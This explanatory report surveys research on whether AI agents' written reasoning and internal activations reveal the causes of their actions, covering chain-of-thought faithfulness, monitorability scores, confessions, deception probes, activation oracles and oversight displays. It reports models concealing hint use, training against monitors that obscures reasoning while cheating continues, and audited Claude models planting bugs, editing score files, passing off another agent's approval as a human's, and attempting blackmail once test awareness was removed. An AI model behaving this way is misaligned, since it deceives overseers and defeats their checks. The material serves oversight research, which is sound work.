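Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C. They then ask the same question with a cue that points to A, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours A. If the answer changes to A, the cue probably caused the change. Finally, they check whether the reasoning text mentions the cue.

If a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of 1,000 questions and mentions the hint in 50 of those cases, its acknowledgement rate is 25%. The other 800 questions don't count because the hint had no visible effect on them. Some of the 200 switches may be due to chance, since models often vary their answers, so careful studies measure how often the model picks the hinted answer without seeing the hint.

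Faithfulness is the match between a stated reason and the actual cause. The experiment tests one aspect of it, whether the text mentions a single known influence, the hint. A text that mentions the hint could still be wrong about everything else.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to the prompt, such as a pattern in where the right answers appeared in the example questions. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations did not mention the bias. Those models wrote out reasoning because the prompt told them to. Developers have since trained reasoning models to work through a problem in text before they answer, which might have made the text a more faithful account of how the models reach their answers.

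Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young repeated the experiment in 2026 on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs.

| Study | Model | Hint-influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025, as cited by Young | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Anthropic, 2025, as cited by Young | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
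| Young, lowest of 12 models | Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |
| Young, highest of 12 models | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |

The two studies are hard to compare because deciding what counts as an acknowledgement takes judgement. Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods and got overall acknowledgement rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst models in Young's study is much wider, so the model clearly matters. The type of hint also matters, as models acknowledged only 35.5% of the hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer.

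Young also reports that when training in Anthropic's study rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more, but their reasoning text acknowledged this less than 2% of the time. Texts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so detail in an explanation is not a sign of candor.

An agent often picks up misleading cues from files and tool results instead of the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether the source of the cue matters. They gave 15 open-weight models the same information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, in either the user's message or a tool result. They then checked whether the reasoning text stated a decision to tailor the answer.

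All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from a user message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated the preference directly. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between tool results and user messages.

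This experiment is the closest of these studies to the disk agent's situation, although it concerned opinions rather than deletions and the researchers wrote the tool call instead of letting the model choose it. If a sentence in a maintenance guide led to the deletion, the agent would have read it through a tool, and the models in the experiment were least likely to state what they were doing when text reached them that way.

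*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on standard test questions with no artificial hints planted in them. One sign of it is a model giving the same answer to two logically contradictory questions, with a different argument for each. Models trained to reason did better but were still not entirely faithful.

### Is it unfaithful to leave out a hint?

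Some researchers think these experiments use too strict a standard. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to treating every unmentioned hint as proof of unfaithful reasoning. Doing so assumes that a model's internal computation could be written out as a complete step-by-step account, but no short text could list every influence on an answer.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, distinguishes strict from relaxed faithfulness in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). Suppose a model is given the hint "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". In its reasoning text, it claims it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The text fails the strict test because it gives a false source for the numbers, but it passes the relaxed test because it shows every major step from the hint to the answer and an attentive reader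 would notice that the dream was unrelated to the original problem.

The objection shows that reasoning text has some value, but it is less reassuring for the engineer with the missing archive. The text can omit one of a hundred minor influences without much harm, but if it omits the sentence in the maintenance guide that determined the agent's decision, the engineer will fix the wrong thing.

### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

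A model can easily follow a hint without writing anything if the hint states the answer outright. Harder tasks are different because current models pass their input through a fixed number of layers to generate each token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a sufficiently long series of dependent steps doesn't fit into one such pass. The model has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back, much as a person uses paper for long division. Korbak and colleagues call this a necessity to think out loud. They consider models' propensity to think out loud when they don't need to a less dependable basis for oversight.

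Emmons and colleagues tested the idea in 2025 on Google's Gemini models. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) describes that experiment and repeats it on 11 models from six families. The hints were either simple, with a wrong answer in a tag next to the question, or complex, with a rule from which the model had to calculate the wrong answer.

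All 11 models chose the hinted answer more often when given a simple hint. Dhoot and colleagues measured how often the hint influenced a model without acknowledgement by taking the share of answers that silently followed the hint and subtracting the share that matched it by chance. For simple hints, the result ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but its reasoning almost always disclosed this.

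A model may ignore a complex hint because it can't work it out, or because it becomes less inclined to follow a hint once it has to spell out the calculation. Dhoot and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart. Either would help an overseer, but if the first is right, a more capable model could work out the hint and follow it.

METR's experiment gives stronger evidence that a model's written reasoning is informative when the model uses a hint. METR wrote mathematical problems too hard for the models and supplied clues to the answers. Each answer was a whole number that a model was unlikely to guess, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. In 21,272 runs where the models could not decipher the clue without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the text plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

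The researchers also gave another model the problem, the reasoning text and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used a clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the cases with a clue and 96.2% of those without. It still identified about 99% of the cases with a clue when the clue was so simple that the first model didn't need to reason about it. So reasoning text that doesn't mention an influence can still contain enough signs for a reader to detect it.

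These figures come from favourable conditions. METR used an unusual prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, which could have made them mention the clues more often. If only one run in 1,000 is bad, a detector with these error rates raises about 38 false alarms for each bad run it catches.

Whether a task requires written reasoning also depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues compared models' accuracy with and without it and found that most of the models needed it to multiply large numbers, but Opus 4.8 hardly did. An overseer therefore can't assume that a result for one model applies to its successor. Even when a model does need written reasoning, monitoring that reasoning can fail, according to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026).

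Reasoning text is therefore most useful for catching elaborate misconduct, such as a plan with many dependent steps, and less reliable for catching a quick misjudgement. Deciding that a folder of old logs is safe to empty takes almost no reasoning, so the disk agent could delete the archive without writing down why. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms will always require difficult reasoning, especially once companies routinely trust agents with high-stakes tasks.

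### How researchers measure monitorability

Monitorability is how well a reader can predict or detect the behaviour of interest from the reasoning text, so it depends on the reader as well as the text. Li and colleagues asked a jury of three language models to judge another model's analyses of security flaws. The jury received the program code, the reasoning, the final answer and even the correct answer, but gave the right verdict in only 42% of cases, less than the 53% it would have scored by always voting "correct". Two human experts agreed with each other moderately well, so the material seems to have contained information that the jury did not use, and a stronger jury might have done better.

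OpenAI measures monitorability with a set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in *Monitoring Monitorability* in December 2025. In each test, a model does a task while a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The researchers then compare the monitor's answer with the known truth. There are three types of test:

| Type of test | What the monitor has to detect | How it might apply to the disk agent |
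|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a planted change influenced the result | Add a misleading sentence to the maintenance guide |
| Process | Which steps the model took to a solution | Determine whether the agent compared the files with the backup schedule |
| Outcome | Whether the result has a certain property | Predict whether the agent deleted anything outside the permitted folders |

The score has to penalise both missed cases and false alarms. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which uses six of these tests, defines one such score, the g-mean, as the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly clears. OpenAI reports the square of the g-mean:

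g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of harmless ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no harmless cases, and a coin toss scores 0.25.

OpenAI compares monitors that receive only the reasoning text, only the actions and outputs, or both. In general, monitors do better with longer reasoning texts, and those that receive the reasoning do substantially better than those that receive only the actions. Actions are often enough to reveal a highly destructive step, but they are less useful for deciding whether poor work was deliberate, since an honest mistake can look the same.

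A simpler approach is to grade the text itself. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model rate legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). This is easy enough for a developer to repeat after every change to a model. But a text could score well on both and still give a false reason, and Emmons and colleagues say the method should complement, not replace, tests with deliberately evasive models.

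### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning text of GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Averaged across the tests, a monitor that received only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol for most text lengths. A monitor that received everything also generally did worse. OpenAI had not asked the model to hide anything in these tests.

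The main reason is that Astra writes shorter reasoning texts, which are more often empty or nearly empty and more likely to leave out the evidence a monitor needs. Much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared longer texts of similar length, but it remained in a few tests. On some health questions, for example, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers to the same questions, however, cited the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have missed some of these admissions.

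Astra can also do much more without any written reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute which suggest that the tasks Astra can manage this way may have become about ten times longer, measured in human working time. This weakens the most reassuring argument for reading the text, because the model now needs to write down its steps for fewer tasks. OpenAI does not plan to let customers turn reasoning off altogether.

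Astra also has more control over its reasoning text. When users gave instructions about the style or content of this text, Astra followed them in 60.9% of cases at a length of about 1,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. Reasoning text is weaker evidence of what produced a model's actions if the model can shape it at will, though having such control doesn't prove that a model misuses it.

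OpenAI has not established why this control increased. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning text directly, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture are not responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's use of "looped Transformers" alarmed several safety experts. They were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

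OpenAI released the model anyway, arguing that Astra broke safety and security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in its alignment tests. That is relevant, but some of the evidence for good behaviour comes from monitors, and a drop in flags means less if the monitor has less to read. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to check the model's alignment, but it has not said what the limit is.

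### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

When reasoning models are trained, automated graders score their work, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI keeps these graders from seeing the chain of thought. This may seem odd, since a grader that saw it could penalise any text that mentions a plan to cheat.

Such a penalty acts directly on the text but only indirectly on the behaviour. A model can avoid it by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning that it cheats, and the grader can't easily tell which has happened. Dhoot and colleagues cite earlier work by OpenAI researchers showing that training against a monitor can make the reasoning obscure while the misconduct continues. If graders score only the results, training puts less pressure on the model to write reasoning that looks good. Korbak and colleagues point out that the reasoning may then contain signs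 of misconduct that training has removed from the final answer.

Training a model's answers to please people can also change its reasoning, even if graders never see that reasoning, because the same weights generate both. Dhoot and colleagues tracked an openly published model, OLMo-3, through its stages of training. It was most open about using hints after training on worked examples. After the next stage, training on preferred and rejected responses, it followed hints less often but was more likely to conceal it when it did. Later training did not restore the openness. The study covers only one model family, so other developers may get different results.

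Leaving the text alone also has a drawback. Korbak and colleagues think that guiding a model's reasoning directly might make it reason more safely, and they don't want a commitment to readable reasoning to rule this out. They propose that developers measure monitorability during training, publish the results and weigh any loss against other gains. Astra's results show why even a company that tries to protect the text needs to take these measurements.

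### Rewarding a confession

In December 2025, OpenAI described an experiment with another source of evidence, which it calls a confession. After the model finishes its work, it writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards this report only for honesty, and nothing the model admits in it affects the reward for the work.

The separation matters because an ordinary report often serves two purposes. Suppose a grader gives the disk agent one point for a successful clean-up and deducts half a point if the report admits a skipped check. The agent scores higher by leaving the admission out. With a separate reward for honesty, the agent loses points only if it omits the skipped check, so it scores higher by being honest even when its work was bad. The method also does not grade the chain of thought, which avoids the pressure that grading would create.

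To judge whether confessions work, an overseer needs to know how often the model breaks a rule and fails to admit it. Counting confessions can mislead, because a model that confessed after every task would never miss a fault, but its confessions would be useless. False confessions therefore matter as much as missed ones, as with any other monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI still listed confessions only as a possible future aid to its monitoring, alongside measurements of the model's internal activity.

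A model can confess only to what it represents as a fault. Suppose the disk agent treats old database logs as temporary files. If it reports honestly, it will say that it deleted temporary files and broke no rule. The report would be sincere, in that nothing in the model contradicts it, but the archive would still be gone. An agent also cannot confess to an influence it did not notice. If it followed the maintenance guide without registering that the guide was out of date, it would have no fault to report.

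The training has a similar limit, because the grader must be able to recognise an honest report. The grader can reward an agent for admitting that it never opened a file, since the transcript shows which files it opened, but has no comparable way to check whether the agent has described its motive correctly. Confessions therefore seem better suited to exposing the false claims of completion that Smyth and colleagues found than to revealing intentions. An overseer should investigate when an agent confesses, but should not take a clean report as proof that the agent did nothing wrong.

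### What users get to read

When a supplier hides the raw reasoning text, as OpenAI does for some models, users see at most a summary. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may leave out hesitation, changes of direction and self-correction, and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. If the disk agent wrote "these might be archived logs, but probably not" and the summary reads "identified temporary files", the engineer never sees the one remark that would have prompted a check.

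The final answer is a poor substitute for the reasoning text because it leaves out most acknowledgements of the hint. In a keyword search of Young's results, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, though brevity could explain part of the gap, since a final answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning.

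Outside evaluators can face the same restriction. Apollo had access to Astra's reasoning for two of its three days of testing. It had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Astra replaced, so it had to use GPT-5.5 as the comparison when checking whether Astra's reasoning referred unusually often to being in a test.

Publishing all reasoning text would let users report problems, but Korbak and colleagues do not recommend for or against it. A company whose customers can read all the text has a legal and commercial interest in training the model to write reasoning that looks safe, which could make the text less informative for everyone. A sensible compromise would be for suppliers to store the raw text and release it to the customer or an auditor after an incident, when it is most useful as evidence.

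A customer without the raw text can still test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites, as with a classifier's explanation. Suppose the agent says it deleted the files because they were old. An engineer can give the files recent dates on a copy of the server and run the agent again several times. The engineer can then restore the original dates and repeat the runs without the maintenance guide.

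## Can measurements inside the model check what it says?

An engineer can rerun the disk agent without the maintenance guide to find out whether the guide influenced the deletion. The rerun does not show how the model got from the guide to a delete command. Finding that out requires access to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers in its calculations. These numbers are not written as an explanation for a reader, so they can provide evidence independent of the model's own account.

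### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. The model uses two paths at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other finds the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

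When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That method gives 95, but when they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same two paths as before. They attribute the mismatch to the fact that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do arithmetic by a different process, which can settle on any calculation that works.

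This example proves that a model can give a fluent, mathematically sound explanation that does not describe what it did. Nothing suggests deception, since the model had nothing to gain from giving the textbook version. But one example can't show how often this happens. The model solved a simple sum without writing any reasoning, and an agent that works through a clean-up in writing may describe its steps more accurately.

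The tracing is also indirect. Lindsey and colleagues build a substitute for the model out of parts they can interpret, follow the steps in the substitute, and then test their conclusions on the original. The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Finding the feature that drives the behaviour

A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something recognisable, such as "the sum ends in 5". To check a stated reason, a researcher has to measure the feature that caused the behaviour, but a model's activations also contain a lot of information that doesn't affect a given decision. If a folder name includes the word "backup", the disk agent's activations will probably reflect this whether or not it affected which files the agent chose.

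The usual way to test whether a feature helps cause a behaviour is to change the feature and see whether the behaviour changes. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when the model completed an academic citation, because the year depended on the journal's volume number. When they replaced it with the feature for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, so the original feature was part of the cause.

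The same test can show that a feature is present but not in use. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in one language and replaced its internal pattern for that language with the pattern for another. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The pattern for "Spanish" was present during both tasks, but the model used it only to name the language.

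### Probes trained to detect deception

Researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect deception. They record a model's activations for honest and deceptive statements, adjust the probe's weights until its scores separate the two groups, and test the probe on new examples.

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on models that argued for answers to factual questions, including plausible but wrong answers. On the smallest models, with 1.5 billion weights, the probes did no better than chance. They were right 70% to 80% of the time on models with more than 7 billion weights, and more than 90% of the time on versions trained to reason.

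Deception is presumably rare in ordinary work, so even a probe with 90% accuracy would mostly flag honest statements. If 10 in 10,000 statements were deceptive, and the probe erred equally often on honest and deceptive ones, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. An overseer could use such a probe to choose transcripts for a closer look, but not to accuse an agent of lying.

Boxo and colleagues also found that many different patterns correlate with deception, from 20 in one small model to nearly 100 in larger ones. A probe can therefore do well by measuring a pattern that the model doesn't use. Even a perfect deception probe would miss an honest mistake. If the disk agent's activations represent the archive as temporary files, its report of "nothing lost" is wrong but not deceptive, so the probe wouldn't flag it.

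### Asking a second model

A probe tests for one property, which its designer has to choose in advance. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer, in plain language, any question about another model's activations. To build one, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a copy of the model they want to examine on about a million examples. In some, the copy has to answer a question about a set of activations, and in others it has to predict the words just before or after the text that produced them. They then run the original model on a prompt, record its activations about halfway through its layers, and feed them into the oracle along with a question.

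Researchers tested the oracles on models that others had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In a second test, a model followed hidden instructions that it received in coded form, and the oracle identified the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52%. The oracles improved on earlier methods but were still often wrong. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, a method that used only the model's text did better than the oracle.

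Oracles also give wrong answers without any sign of uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on secret words and found them right in 17% to 65% of cases. The confidence an oracle stated when asked was not a useful signal. In one example, it was 100% for both a right answer and a wrong one. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the same answer came back worked much better, giving 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

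All four oracles were also more accurate when they had to choose from a list of the 20 possible words, and the accuracy of one more than doubled. An auditor of the disk agent might therefore learn more by asking "did the model treat these files as temporary or as archived?" than by asking why it deleted them. The order of the options can influence the answer, so *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses both orders when it asks an oracle whether a model believes it is being tested.

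Even a correct answer from an oracle may tell the auditor nothing beyond what is in the transcript. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains that a concept can also be present in the activations even if the oracle can't name it. If an oracle finds no sign that the disk agent considered the backups, that is therefore only weak evidence that the agent ignored them. An oracle's answer is still text from a language model, so the auditor needs to test it like any other statement.

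### Injecting a concept

Researchers can also test whether a model can report on its own activations. They record the activation pattern for a concept, add it to the model's activations while it processes an unrelated text, and ask the model whether it notices anything. Because they chose the concept, they know what a correct report would be. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness* (2025), which Karvonen and colleagues cite, found that models can sometimes detect the added pattern and describe the concept.

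In their version, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought and asked it to say what it detected. While the model processed the question, they injected the pattern for a concept such as "lightning". The model named the injected concept in most trials (54% in one set of tests). When the researchers disabled a small group of components that pass such patterns along, the rate fell to 9%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen components did not lower it. The reports therefore depended on the model's internal state and were not just plausible guesses.

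A miss rate of 46% is high for a concept that the researchers had deliberately made strong. False reports are also a problem. When the researchers injected no concept and started the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, the most likely next word was "elephant". An agent that has to explain a deletion is in a similar position, because the question assumes that it has a reason to give.

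Injection experiments show that a model can sometimes describe an internal state, but they don't establish that it does so when explaining an ordinary decision, and in the addition example it did not.

### Which contents can a model put into words?

Gurnee and colleagues looked for the internal contents that a model can report. For each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, they estimated which pattern of activations makes the model more likely to write it later, averaging over 1,000 varied texts. They can then compare the model's activations at any moment with these patterns and list the words that fit best. They call the method the Jacobian lens because the Jacobian describes how small changes in the activations affect the output.

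The contents that the model can report make up a small part of its internal activity. Typically about 25 of the lens's patterns are active at once, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. Yet the model's reports depend almost entirely on them. In one experiment, the model had to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers split the model's internal representation of each item into the part that matched the lens's patterns and a much larger remainder. When they replaced the first part with that of another item, the other item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder.

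A model can also use information in a form that it can't report. The model continued a text with lines of roughly equal length and broke the lines in about the right places, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and changing them inside the model changed its answer from 46 characters to 65. The same kind of change didn't affect where the model broke the lines.

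Asking a model a question can therefore make information reportable without showing how the model used it before. If the disk agent has sorted thousands of similar alerts, it might label a new one "routine" the way the model breaks lines. If someone then asked why, the agent could correctly cite the 92% reading and the 95% limit, even if it hadn't compared them when it chose the label.

Self-reports are more likely to be accurate when a task takes several steps of reasoning. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. When a factual question had an unstated middle step, replacing that step inside the model changed the answer to match in 54% to 70% of trials, depending on the model. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that removing the most active reportable contents nearly eliminated multi-step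 reasoning, but the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

This fits the earlier finding that written reasoning is more informative about elaborate plans than about quick judgements. But Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet predict which tasks use the reportable contents. Even when a model could report something, it may not.

### Audits of Claude models

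Anthropic has used the lens in alignment audits, which check for model behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intend. The table shows four cases from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

| What the model did | Words that the lens showed |
|---|---|
| Failed to find a bug, then planted one and presented it as a discovery | "panic" as it changed course, "fake" as it began to add the bug |
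| Edited a score file instead of improving the system | "manipulation" as it typed the numbers, "realistic" as it decided to make the edit |
| Replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one without saying so | "hiding" at the tool call, "secret" after the wrong result |
| Had another agent approve its action, then used this as a human's approval | "fake" and "fraud" as it wrote the message, "unsafe" as it acted |

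A careful reader of the transcripts could have found all four actions without the lens, but the lens added evidence about whether they were innocent mistakes. The last case is especially relevant to the deletion rule. An action log could show that the approval came from another agent rather than a person, but an engineer might attribute that to confusion over who was allowed to approve. The words "fake" and "fraud" make that explanation less plausible.

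The words need careful interpretation, though. Gurnee and colleagues note that "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned its wrong result, and attribute it to instructions that described tool calls as private. The lens also lists words without showing how they relate. "Backup", "delete" and "safe" could mean that the backups are safe to delete or that deleting them is unsafe. Some lists make no sense. The researchers also selected these four cases, so the cases don't show how often "fake" appears when an agent has done nothing wrong.

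In an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, the lens helped explain a false report. The model searched for recent research on how AI models work, and the auditor returned made-up results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its team in this field. The model did not mention these results and described invented research progress instead. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model processed the results, which suggests that the model left them out because it had recognised them as an attempt to manipulate it. From the transcript alone, it might seem to have overlooked them.

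The lens can also help auditors judge whether a good result in a test would hold outside it. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early on. When Gurnee and colleagues removed these patterns, the share of runs in which the model called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). Its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test.

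### Staged examples and new situations

Critics can object that researchers don't know when a model is being deceptive, so they have to train their probes on staged examples. A probe might then learn to recognise role-play or arguments for wrong answers rather than deception. The lens avoids part of this problem because it needs no examples of deception, but somebody still has to decide which words count as suspicious.

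One of Gurnee and colleagues' own tests shows why that is difficult. They examined a model that other researchers had trained first on documents about ways to cheat at programming tasks and then on the tasks themselves, where it learned to cheat. When they asked it for ordinary code, such as a program to check credit card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "secretly". A normal model showed almost none of these words. However, the words were already common after the first stage of training, before the model had learned to cheat. They may partly reflect what the model had learned about cheating from the documents, and they don't prove that a particular program contains a cheat.

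A measurement that works in the laboratory may also fail on a deployed agent. For example, probes tested on factual questions may not work on shell commands. Karvonen and colleagues partly address this problem, because their oracles found secrets in specially trained models whose activations were not in the oracles' training data. But the researchers acknowledge that those models differed from the originals in only a few ways, whereas commercial training changes much more. A developer can reduce the risk by measuring error rates again for each new version and on the kind of work the agent does.

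The lens might miss well-practised misconduct entirely, because automatic processing can bypass the reportable contents. Gurnee and colleagues therefore do not claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient. They recommend using it to flag transcripts for review, which is sensible because it takes little compute and a reviewer can check each flag against the log.

Training can also change what the lens shows. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its average dishonesty score on a test of fabrication, where 1 is the worst, fell from 0.25 to 0.07 even when nobody interrupted it. Words such as "truth" and "ethical" appeared more often in the lens, and removing the patterns for these words from the activations raised the score to 0.22. Here the model's behaviour improved as its activations changed.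 But if a developer rewarded a model for showing no suspicious words in the lens, the training might remove the words without changing the behaviour, as grading reasoning text can.

### Who can make these measurements?

A company that uses a hosted model normally receives only its text, and so does a regulator unless the supplier cooperates. Outside evaluators may get little more. Apollo Research, for example, could not read even GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning. Most overseers cannot measure anything inside the model, so lack of access is a greater obstacle for them than the error rates.

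Companies that run an openly published model on their own computers don't have this problem. Gurnee and colleagues released their code, and Karvonen and colleagues needed only about 10 hours on a single high-end processor to train an oracle for a model with 8 billion weights. These companies would still need staff who can interpret the results.

For closed models, the supplier could make the measurements and publish the error rates, or let an independent evaluator make them under a duty of confidentiality. After a serious incident, the EU's AI Office might be able to obtain measurements by using its power to order access to AI systems. The disk agent's customer would probably need a contract that requires the supplier to investigate.

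The supplier would not have to store the activations of every run, because the model calculates them from its weights and the text. If someone discovers six months later that the archive is missing, a supplier that kept the exact model version and the complete transcript, including any hidden reasoning, could recalculate the activations almost exactly. But if the supplier makes the measurement, the customer has to trust it to report a result that may show its own product was at fault.

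## Do people oversee agents better when they see more?

Most overseers can't measure a model's activations, so they depend on what the agent's software shows them, such as a plan, a list of steps or a request for approval. More information helps only if people use it to catch mistakes. In several experiments, people caught few mistakes, and one improved display left its users more confident in wrong answers.

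### Three levels of transparency

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, asked this question before language-model agents existed. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) sort what a military robot's operator needs to see into three levels. They adapted the levels from a theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the parts of a situation, understands them, and then predicts what will happen next.

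| Level | What the operator sees | Disk example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goals and proposed actions | "The disk is 92% full. I plan to delete 212 files." |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | "The files are over 30 days old, and I have no budget for more disk space." |
| 3 | The outcome it expects, and how uncertain that is | "Usage will fall to 84%. I don't know whether a backup needs the files." |

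Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only two of the three, the proposed action and the expected outcome. That would suit the engineer on call at 02:14, because the remark about backups is the only line in the table that gives a reason to refuse.

Chen and colleagues want operators to accept an agent's suggestions when it is right and override them when it is wrong. They don't expect transparency to increase trust. If a display reveals that an agent is unreliable, trust should fall. They also warn that extra information takes effort to read.

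In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues varied the transparency of an agent that helped participants command a group of unmanned vehicles. The agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission, and every participant completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels. In three of the eight missions at each level, the first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions, so an operator who always accepted it would have erred in nine of the 24 missions.

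When the display showed more information, participants performed better and trusted the agent more, and their workload and response times did not increase. More trust is a doubtful benefit when the agent is wrong in three of eight missions, but the better performance suggests that participants were not simply accepting more of its plans.

Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that adding uncertainty information to the display did not increase trust any further. In a related study, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), operators' performance improved, but the interface seemed to become less usable once it showed uncertainty. A company that designs its displays only for user satisfaction might remove the information that helps operators most.

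These experiments used narrow tasks and displays that researchers had designed. A language-model agent may take hundreds of steps, and it writes its own reasons for them, which may be wrong.

### Reviewing an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight. The agent, built on the now outdated GPT-3.5, wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. The researchers chose three tasks for which the plan was correct and three for which it was flawed. They grouped participants by what they could change.

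| What participants could change | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| Each action | 53% |
| The plan | 47% |
| The plan and each action | 56% |

The differences between these averages could be due to chance, but involvement mattered in some tasks. In the currency task, the plan combined two transactions in one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Nobody succeeded without editing the plan, and only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it succeeded. In a task where the agent tended to book a trip that didn't match the request, checking each action raised the success rate from 3–6% to 22–23%. Editing could also spoil a good plan. In the alarm-setting task, success fell from 95% to 75% among participants who could edit the plan but not the actions.

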